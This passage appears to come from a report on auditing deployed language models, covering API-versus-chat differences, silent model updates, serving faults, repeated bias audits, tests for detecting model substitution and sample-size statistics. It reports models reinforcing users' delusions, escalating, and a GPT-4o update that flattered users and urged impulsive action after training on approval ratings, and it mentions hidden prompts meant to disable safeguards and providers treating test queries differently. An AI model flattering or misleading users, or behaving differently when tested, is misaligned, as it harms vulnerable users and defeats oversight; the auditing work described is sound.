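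Two research assistants graded every reply. They marked each instance of four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are the total strength per reply, averaged over conversations and graders.

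| Score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. Its negative score was nearly twice as high, and its score for suggesting help, which weights suggestions by strength, was about 40 times lower. That ratio is imprecise because the API score of 0.02 amounts to only a few mild suggestions over 280 replies, and one or two more would change the ratio a lot. But the difference is large, and the graders agreed more on help suggestions than on any other behaviour.

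The gap reversed with GPT-5, whose chat version had a slightly higher negative score and a lower positive one. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for GPT-4o's gap. If we treat the conversations as independent samples, both GPT-4o differences are more than 2.5 times their standard errors. For GPT-5, the difference in positive scores is about 1.8 times its standard error and the difference in negative scores is less than half its standard error, so both could be due to chance. GPT-5's results don't support the idea that ChatGPT is always safer than the API.

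Tests through the API also correctly showed that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, but they overstated the improvement for ChatGPT users. The score for suggesting help rose from almost zero to 1.50 through the API, but only from 0.81 to 0.85 in ChatGPT. Negative behaviour fell to about a sixth of its earlier level through the API and to less than a third in ChatGPT.

The API version of GPT-4o started reinforcing delusions and escalating almost at once. The ChatGPT version was more cautious at first, but the two versions' scores for these behaviours converged after about turn 15. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT initially calmed the user and recommended professional help, then suddenly began to escalate around turn 7. This may be because the product's instructions lose influence as the conversation fills the context. A test of only a few turns would have made GPT-4o in ChatGPT look considerably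 safer than it was in longer conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues can't say what produced the gap. Around that time, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. There was no sign that this also applied to the API. Such routing could make GPT-4o in ChatGPT look more like GPT-5. Timing may also have affected the GPT-5 results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October, close to when the API tests took place, to help ChatGPT's default model respond to distress.

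The requests also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many companies' models. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, found that companies' own models received extra context through OpenRouter that the caller hadn't sent. This finding came a year after the delusion tests and may not apply to them, but it means that even API results can be affected by context the researcher didn't choose.

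The sample is small, both models are old, and the two graders agreed only moderately overall (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). However, the main results held when the team used either grader alone or GPT-5 as the grader. The exact scores are of little use for judging today's products, but the results are good evidence that the gap between an API and a chat product can be large and can differ between two models from the same company.

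### Why a fixed correction doesn't work

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument that treats ethnic groups as extended families and migration as genetic loss. In February 2026 they tested eight models through both the API and the free websites. Three models gave higher average ratings through the API, and five gave higher ones on the website. Gemini 3 Pro rated the argument 15 through the API and 36 on the website, while GPT-5.2 rated it about 20 in both. Refusals showed no consistent pattern either. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating in all 15 website runs but gave a rating of 25 every time through the API, while GPT-5.1 Chat sometimes refused through the API.

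The largest gap was for Grok 4.1 Fast, which averaged 75 through the API and 5.5 on the website. The website average came from thirteen zeros, a 40 and a 42, often given with no explanation. Scarso and colleagues interpret these ratings as a malfunction rather than a considered rejection of the claim. Three months earlier the two averages had been almost the same, 75 and 72, so a comparison made then would not have predicted the later gap between the API and the website.

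Subtracting the Stanford average of 3.4 points from every API score barely brings the scores closer to the chat scores, even on the data that produced the average. Across the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the typical difference between the API and chat scores falls only from 3.7 points to 3.4, and over 40% of the estimates get worse. Claude Haiku's sycophancy score would still be 25 points too high, while GPT 5.3 Instant's score on stereotypes, already too low, would drop further.

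API tests are still good evidence. Large differences they found between systems often appeared in chat too. The expert-knowledge ranking held, for example, and GPT-5 had far fewer negative behaviours than GPT-4o in both settings. For products that businesses build on the API, an API test that includes the business's system prompt and tools may also reflect real use better than a test of ChatGPT.

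API results are least reliable for close rankings, exact rates, and behaviour that a company is likely to adjust in its own product, such as refusals, flattery and responses to distress. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also reports systematic differences in content moderation between the API and web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Safety auditors are most concerned with these behaviours, so testing through the API for convenience distorts their results more than it distorts tests of arithmetic.

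A reasonable compromise is to run most tests through the API, then put a random sample of the same questions to the chat product at about the same time. The auditor has to do this separately for each system and each behaviour, because the gap may be small in mathematics but large in sycophancy. If the two sets of answers differ, the auditor can report both and base any claim about the product only on the chat sample. Readers also need to know whether a study used the API or the chat product. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes this in its reporting checklist because routing and other differences may change the responses. Wang, Baumann and colleagues have released their software for running chat tests, but they warn that providers' terms of service may restrict automated browsing even for research.

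## How long does an audit result stay true?

An audit describes a system as it was on the days of the test. The company can change the system the next day, often without changing the name that users and auditors see. For instance, ChatGPT's answers to election questions changed between CITP's two audits, which were less than two weeks apart.

Three kinds of change can make an old result wrong. The company may put a new model under the old name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives the example of Google, which announced on 8 October 2026 that Gemini 3.8 Flash now answers requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The company may also keep the model but serve it differently. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it added a new safety filter and left the model's *weights* (its trained parameters) unchanged. Finally, a fault may affect only some requests, so an auditor's questions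 may all get normal answers while other people's don't.

Researchers have known for years that models can change without notice. As Facchini recounts, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two months in mathematics, code and the handling of sensitive questions. OpenAI hadn't disclosed when or how it had updated the models. But when Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), whom Facchini also cites, tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managers' decisions, they got largely the same answers from an early and a late version.

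### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch in May 2024. The best-known update began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

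The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests on fixed sets of questions, and users in the small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test and trial results, and released the update because the trial users had responded well.

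The trial was a poor check for sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people used the product, and OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. A model trained partly to win approval should do well in a test of approval, whether through better answers or flattery. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

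By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. An auditor testing GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have got the old model on the 23rd, the new one on the 26th, the new one with different instructions early on the 28th, and the old one again on the 30th. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised afterwards to test for sycophancy before each release and to announce even small updates.

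### Faults in part of the traffic

A few months later, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, while others saw no change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, which sent many more short requests to those servers by mistake. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

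The other two faults began in late August and affected token selection. A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic also rewrote its code for selecting tokens, which exposed an error in the software that translates programs for those chips. That error sometimes removed the most probable token from the options. Whether it did depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

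The routing fault affected a much larger share of people than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is partly because each message is another chance to encounter the fault. If a fault independently affects 0.8% of messages, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of encountering it at least once.

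But the messages weren't independent, because a follow-up usually went to the same server as the message before it. Some people therefore got a series of poor answers and others got none. This also makes long conversations less useful for finding a fault. At the 0.8% rate, 200 questions in separate conversations have an 80% chance of including at least one misrouted request. If an auditor asks the same questions in ten conversations of 20 questions each, and each conversation stays on one server, the chance is 8%.

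The results would also have depended on where the auditor bought access. On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The two token faults didn't affect either platform.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries them on a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a model answers 90% of 500 questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a typical error of roughly 1.3 points. A fault in 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than that error.

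Users' complaints were a better signal, but they described different symptoms on different platforms, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic announced that it had identified the causes in its public notice of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, which would also test the routing.

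### The same audit a year later

Facchini, at the Technical University of Munich, tested how well an audit result lasts by repeating one audit over 13 months. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and name (with matching pronouns). The name signalled the founder's gender and origin. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest less prestigious universities in the same three countries. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, so a single run took 5,400 calls.

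The first run took place on 14 September 2025 with four models. Exactly a year later, Facchini tested the one original model still available under its old name, newer models from the same four developers, and Claude Fable 5.1. The original pitch was for an AI language-learning tool, and a third round in October 2026 added five others. The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls.

The table gives the extra amount that founders from elite universities received on average, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

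| Model in September 2025 | Extra for elite founders | What happened to the model | Extra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | €12,966 (same model), €24,987 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €21,051 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | The hosting company withdrew it from the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 | €75,055 (DeepSeek-V4 Pro) |
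| Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €19,691 (Mistral Large 2512) |

The preference for elite education lasted, appearing in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across five developers. In October, six models judged six pitches each, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't claim the preference is unfair, since a famous degree might be relevant to an investor.

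The form of the preference was less stable. DeepSeek-V3.1 invested in elite founders 7 percentage points more often than in others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor invested in elite founders 33 percentage points more often, but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds, even though the total advantage had more than doubled.

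The choice of scale can mislead an auditor in the same way. The preference of Mistral's model more than doubled when measured in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, but fell slightly in euros, a change that could be due to chance. The standardised figure rose because the new model's investments varied much less, so a similar gap in euros was larger relative to the spread.

GPT-4.1 is the best test of whether an audit result lasts while the model's name stays the same. Facchini requested a dated version, which is not supposed to change, and sent byte-identical prompts. The elite preference fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A preference for founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 to zero, and the penalty for attending a Chinese rather than an American university shrank by 60%. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit changed by more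 than chance would explain (p = 0.005).

It is harder to say which effects changed. Facchini used only 36 names, and a different set might have given different results. When the analysis allows for this and for the nine comparisons, no single change is statistically significant. The audit rules out a fall of more than 0.20 standard deviations in the elite preference. So the main finding about GPT-4.1 was still roughly right after a year, but the smaller findings were probably no longer accurate.

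A model's behaviour can change as much in a few weeks as in a year, as a five-week comparison using the October round shows. GPT-4.1's elite preference hardly moved (0.37 to 0.38), which suggests that its change over the year was more than ordinary variation. DeepSeek's and Mistral's newer models showed no statistically clear change either. But the preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1, although the model's name and settings stayed the same. It halved in GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model's results also varied a lot between the two halves of a single run.

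Facchini acknowledges several limits. There is no record of which model produced the 2025 responses, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the audit can show that the answers changed but not whether OpenAI served GPT-4.1 differently or replaced it. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the comparison of old and new models also includes a year of other changes. The study covers only one task, with one repeat run per model. One repeat is not enough to estimate a model's normal variation, so the change in Claude may be noise.

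The choice of test case also introduces a selection effect. After seeing the first two rounds of data, Facchini developed the theory that a bias can outlast the models, and chose the elite-education bias as the test case partly because it was large and present in all the models. A bias with these features is more likely than most to survive. The French-name preference, which vanished, may be more typical of the small differences that many audits report.

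Auditors can't count on much warning before a model changes or is retired. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. The companies' stated notice before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for models in general use but gave three for the models in this study. OpenAI's policy also allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons. A legal audit that counts as evidence for a year would outlast any of these notice periods. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a dated model version will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

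### How outsiders can detect a change

An auditor can check for unannounced changes by comparing the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Two different answers don't show that the model has changed, because answers vary from run to run. The auditor therefore collects many answers from each source and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. If the developer has published the weights, the auditor can run the trusted copy on their own computer.

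Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts directly. In their main experiment, the model continues 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, ten times each, and the auditor does the same with the trusted copy. The test then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Let S be the average count. The distance between the two sources is

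D = S(copy, copy) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(copy, service)

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If the service runs the same model, one answer from each source will also match at about 12 positions, and D will be close to zero. If they match at only 9, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. The auditor can test whether a D of 6 could be due to chance by mixing all the answers, dividing them at random into two groups and recalculating D, then repeating this many times. If the random groups almost never have a D that large, the two sources probably differ.

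Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. Some were *quantised*, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory and money. Others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across these alterations was 77%. It also detected a small amount of extra training in more than half of cases, even when that training was on code and the test used Wikipedia. This is encouraging for detecting silent updates, which usually involve extra training.

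They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says no company saw the results before publication.

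A mismatch doesn't mean the answers are worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The match-counting method is also sensitive to trivial differences in format. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used it on a service run by Hugging Face in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, and it reported a difference every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, it reported a difference 21% of the time.

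Zhu and colleagues propose a test that is less sensitive to such details. The auditor sends 100 ordinary requests and collects only one answer to each from the service, but 100 answers to each from the trusted copy. For every position in an answer, the auditor uses the trusted copy to list all possible tokens from most to least probable. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' places in these lists, so unusual wording gets a high score. For each request, the auditor then ranks the service's answer by score among the copy's 100. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely, so the 100 ranks should be evenly spread. Too many near the top would mean that the service often produces wording that is rare for the trusted copy.

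To compare methods, they varied the share of answers that came from an altered model and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. A perfect test would score 1. The rank-based test scored 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards, and 0.39 to 0.64 for heavily quantised models. It scored only 0.05 to 0.13 for models with milder quantisation, which the other tests also mostly failed to detect.

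### Honest differences in serving

Both methods raise the question of what counts as the same service. Companies that run an unaltered model may still choose their own temperature, discourage repeated words or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. A sensitive test can flag all of these. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish such choices from secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model.

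Their test uses one answer to each of 200 requests. The trusted copy reads each answer and computes how surprising it is compared with what the copy would normally write:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the surprise of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the average surprise at that position under the copy's probabilities, σ² is the variance of the surprise at that position, and the sums run over the whole answer. A higher temperature or a new system prompt tends to shift the scores of all 200 answers together. To remove most of this shift, the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores average zero. Answers from a different model should still stand out individually, so the auditor counts those with z above 3.

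To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the count that honest answers would exceed in only 5% of audits, then used the highest of these counts. On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%.

The test's results depend heavily on which settings are listed as legitimate. When the list left out penalties for repeated words, the test flagged the developer's own service for Alibaba's Qwen model in 27% of audits. It also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the auditor wants to know. The model was the advertised one, but people who used the service probably got different answers.

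Mei and colleagues tried 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request, with 10% of the answers coming from the substitute. In 13 of them, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model. With short answers, the detection rate was 33% or 42%, depending on who served the old release. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test never detected it. The test may also miss silent updates, since they too put closely related models under one name. However, the experiments replaced at most a quarter of the answers, while an update usually replaces all of them.

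In the same experiments with short answers, the two older tests detected none of the main substitutions at the 10% rate. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests and recalibrated them to tolerate the same honest settings, which made them less sensitive. The result shows how hard it is to detect a small share of substitutes without raising false alarms, but it isn't a fair measure of how well the older tests do the tasks they were designed for.

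| | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the service | About 10 to each of 20–25 prompts | 1 to each of 100 prompts | 1 to each of 200 prompts |
| What the auditor compares | Matching positions in the text | Rank of each answer among 100 from the copy | Number of very surprising answers |
| Hard to detect | Slightly reduced precision | Mild quantisation | Previous release of the same model |
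| Needs the weights | No, earlier answers will do | Yes | Yes |

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the weights to calculate token probabilities, so an outsider can't use either method to check GPT, Claude or Gemini. Model Equality Testing needs only text, so an auditor who has saved a closed model's earlier answers can use those in place of the trusted copy. The comparison shows whether the service has changed since those answers were collected, but not whether it was serving the advertised model in the first place. A provider could also recognise test queries and treat them differently from ordinary requests.

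Each of the three tests would probably miss a fault as small as Anthropic's first one. If 0.8% of answers came from the wrong servers, an auditor who collected 250 answers would expect only two of them to be affected. Those two would still come from the right model, so they might not look unusual.

The tests also can't show whether the behaviour an auditor reported has changed. A service's wording may change while its refusals stay the same, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues' method lets the auditor replace the count of matching tokens with a score, such as whether an answer is correct. The test then detects differences in that score but misses others.

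An auditor of a closed model can therefore save every answer from the original audit, with its date and any version name the service reports, and repeat a small part of the audit every week. If the new answers differ from the saved ones, or the company announces a change, the auditor repeats the whole audit. Facchini similarly recommends tying new audits to changes in the model instead of to fixed intervals. This routine can also work in a chat product with memory switched off, because the auditor is comparing the whole product, including its hidden instructions, with how it behaved before. Weekly tests in ChatGPT might well have caught the April 2025 update, but only if one had run in the few days before OpenAI withdrew it.

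## How many conversations must an auditor see?

An auditor who repeats part of an audit every week has to decide how many conversations to collect each time. A few hundred will usually reveal a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred, but measuring a behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000 takes millions.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in a share p of its conversations, and an auditor reads n conversations picked at random from production traffic. Each one has a probability of 1 − p of not containing such advice. If the conversations are independent, the probability that the auditor sees no cases at all is

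(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, an auditor who reads 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5% requires reading about 300,000.

An auditor who finds nothing can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the rate. The limit is the rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where it gives an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

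The rule also applies to subgroups. An auditor who finds no dangerous advice in 1,000 conversations can be confident that the overall rate is below 0.3%. If only 50 of those conversations were with teenagers, the auditor can be confident only that the rate for teenagers is below about 6%.

The limit applies only to conversations like those in the sample. If the auditor wrote the questions, even 300,000 clean answers don't limit the rate in production traffic, where people ask different questions. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every case. If a tenth of cases go unnoticed, the limit rises to 3/(0.9n), and the auditor needs about 333,000 conversations to get the same limit as before.

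Measuring a rate takes far more data than finding one case. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula for the sample that has a 95% chance of producing an estimate within a chosen fraction ε of the true rate. For a large population, it simplifies to

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (ε² × p)

In Stevenson's example, a disease infects about 15% of cattle, and testing 545 animals is enough to get within 20% of the true rate. The table applies the formula to rarer behaviour, with the same 20% margin.

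| True rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a case | Conversations to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 96 million |

The number of conversations needed rises because precision depends on how many cases they contain. To estimate the rate to within 20% of its true value, the auditor needs about 96 cases, however rare the behaviour is. A tighter margin requires more. *How many to sample?*, a paper on monitoring animal welfare, calculates that for an outcome with a true rate of 1%, bringing the expected upper confidence limit down to 1.1% takes 29,799 observations, about a hundred times as many as finding one case. The next section covers ways to estimate a rare behaviour's rate without waiting for it to appear.

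### Many turns from few conversations

Turns from the same conversation aren't independent, though auditors often count turns instead of conversations. The turns share a user, a subject and much of the same earlier text, so a model that flatters someone in one turn will probably do it again in the next.

Let r be the correlation between the scores of two turns from the same conversation. Statisticians call it the *intraclass correlation*, and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between conversations. If each turn's score has variance σ², the average of m turns from one conversation has variance

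(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Without the factor in square brackets, this is the variance for independent turns. That factor, called the *design effect*, adds r for each of the m − 1 other turns that a turn resembles. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives the same expression for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the effective sample, the number of independent turns that would give an equally precise estimate.

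Suppose an auditor has 10,000 turns from 500 conversations of 20 turns each, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 10,000 turns give about as much precision as 1,490 independent ones, or about three per conversation. Longer conversations would hardly help, because no conversation can count for more than 1/r independent turns, which is 3.3 here. The auditor could get the same precision from one random turn in each of 1,490 conversations. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* describes the same choice in a health survey and notes that adding more places is more efficient than examining more people in each place.

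The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and an auditor would have to estimate r from a pilot sample. Stevenson reports that r typically lies between 0 and 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and is rarely above 0.4. It can be fairly high in tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives results from Anthropic models on MGSM, a benchmark that asks the same 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent made the average score look almost twice as precise as it was, which corresponds to an r of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the same assumption made the score look three times as precise as it was.

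Even a small r matters when many answers come from one context. In the first section's example of two user groups, where r is about 0.03, a thousand answers from a single context give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

Real conversations also vary in length, which usually makes the loss greater. Rutterford and colleagues account for this with a design effect that multiplies the average length by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. If conversations average 20 turns with a standard deviation of 20, the design effect rises to 12.7, and the 10,000 turns carry only as much information as about 790 independent ones. This figure is cautious, since most analyses of individual answers lose somewhat less. Conversations with the same user also resemble each other, so an auditor who has several from each user should treat the user as the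 cluster.

Ignoring clusters is especially misleading when the auditor finds nothing. If 10,000 turns from 500 conversations contain no cases, a fault that affects whole conversations has had only 500 chances to appear. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of conversations could still have it, whereas treating the turns as independent would give a limit of 0.03% of turns.

These methods are standard in medicine and the social sciences. *evalci* (2026) presents software that applies them to language models, and describes all of the software's routines as decades old. Most published evaluations of models still report a score without an error bar.

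### Shifts that no single answer reveals

Some problems are common but too slight to notice in any single conversation. Suppose a model advises people to ask for a raise of either 5% or 10%, and suggests the larger raise to 55% of men and 45% of women. A reviewer who reads the transcripts one by one will find nothing wrong, because both answers are reasonable and the problem lies only in how often each group gets each one.

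A grader that labels answers as acceptable or unacceptable would miss this too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that such labels don't change when answers become more self-serving but stay acceptable, and adds a second grader that rates answers from 1 to 7.

Reading single answers more carefully wouldn't help much. Suppose an update raises a model's average flattery score by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the political shift that CITP measured before the election. If the scores follow a bell curve, an auditor who knows both versions' averages exactly and sees one answer would correctly guess which version wrote it 52% of the time. With a hundred answers from the same version, the auditor would be right 69% of the time, and with a thousand, 94%.

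In practice, the auditor has to estimate both averages. For two independent groups of answers, Rutterford and colleagues give the number needed in each group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Δ is the shift. An estimated shift is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical error of an estimate. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the estimates would fall below this threshold by chance. If the true shift were 0.84 standard errors larger, the probability of detecting it, called *power*, would be 80%.

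Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes about 1,570 answers per group, and detecting half that shift takes four times as many. The difference in the advice about raises is larger, about 0.2 standard deviations, so about 390 answers per group would be enough. With samples of these sizes, one audit in five would still miss the shift.

Kaplan measured how small a change an actual test could detect. He gave two small open models extra training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether they would become more self-interested, for example by seeking more access than a task required. The test had 30 questions with six paraphrases of each, and Kaplan treated each set of paraphrases as a cluster in the analysis. Every version of the models took the whole test twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although the model had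 not changed.

The test could reliably detect a change of roughly 3 points in a model that gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time. Answers varied more in a model that gave acceptable ones only 63% of the time, and the smallest change the test could reliably detect rose to 8 to 11 points. For a shorter test with 35 harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points. An auditor who reports "no change" after this shorter test could have missed a serious change.

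### What pairing saves

The auditor can often reduce the cost by giving the same prompts to both versions and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Some prompts invite more flattery than others whichever version answers, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation. If the two scores for a prompt have a correlation of ρ, the number of prompts needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²(1 − ρ) / Δ²

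To detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations without pairing, an auditor needs 1,570 answers per group. With pairing, the auditor needs 785 prompts if the correlation between paired answers is 0.5, and 157 if it is 0.9. This agrees with Rutterford and colleagues' rule that an unmatched trial needs 1/(1 − ρ) times the sample of a matched one, where ρ is the correlation.

The correlation can't be high if answers vary a lot by chance. Miller explains that pairing helps only to the extent that the same prompts score high in both versions, since run-to-run variation in one version is unrelated to that in the other. If half of the variance in each version's scores comes from chance, ρ can't exceed 0.5.

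Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the chance part of the variance, but collecting the same number of answers from new prompts usually helps more. Suppose half the variance is chance and the shift differs between prompts, with a variance one tenth of the total. By Miller's formula, an auditor who collects one answer to each prompt from each version needs about 860 prompts. With five answers to each prompt, 235 prompts are enough, but the auditor has to collect almost 1,180 answers from each version instead of 860. Repetition makes more sense when prompts are hard to obtain, for instance when each one requires recruiting another user.

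Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a shortcut for removing chance, because it can change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions correctly 67% of the time on average at temperature 1, but 75% at temperature 0. The effect on rare behaviour could be worse, because a model with a 10% chance of answering a yes-or-no question harmfully will never do so at temperature 0.

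Pairing requires the same prompt in both conditions, so it doesn't directly apply to production traffic. Users write different prompts before and after an update, so the auditor has to compare two independent groups.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a million conversations include 10 true cases, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It finds 9 of the 10 cases, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 conversations, which is about 1,000 false alarms. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of positive results that are real, and by that formula fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are true cases.

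This grader is useless for counting cases by itself, but it is a good filter. A small team can read the 1,009 flagged conversations and find nine of the ten cases. The cases it missed are harder to count. If the team also reads 3,000 random unflagged conversations and finds no cases, the rule of three still allows for about 1,000 cases among the remaining unflagged conversations.

Auditors can correct a grader's count with a method that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. The share of conversations that the grader flags, f, consists of true cases it catches and harmless conversations it flags by mistake:

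f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true prevalence p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for graders, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled answers. The correction works well for common behaviour. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 20% of answers, the corrected rate is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%.

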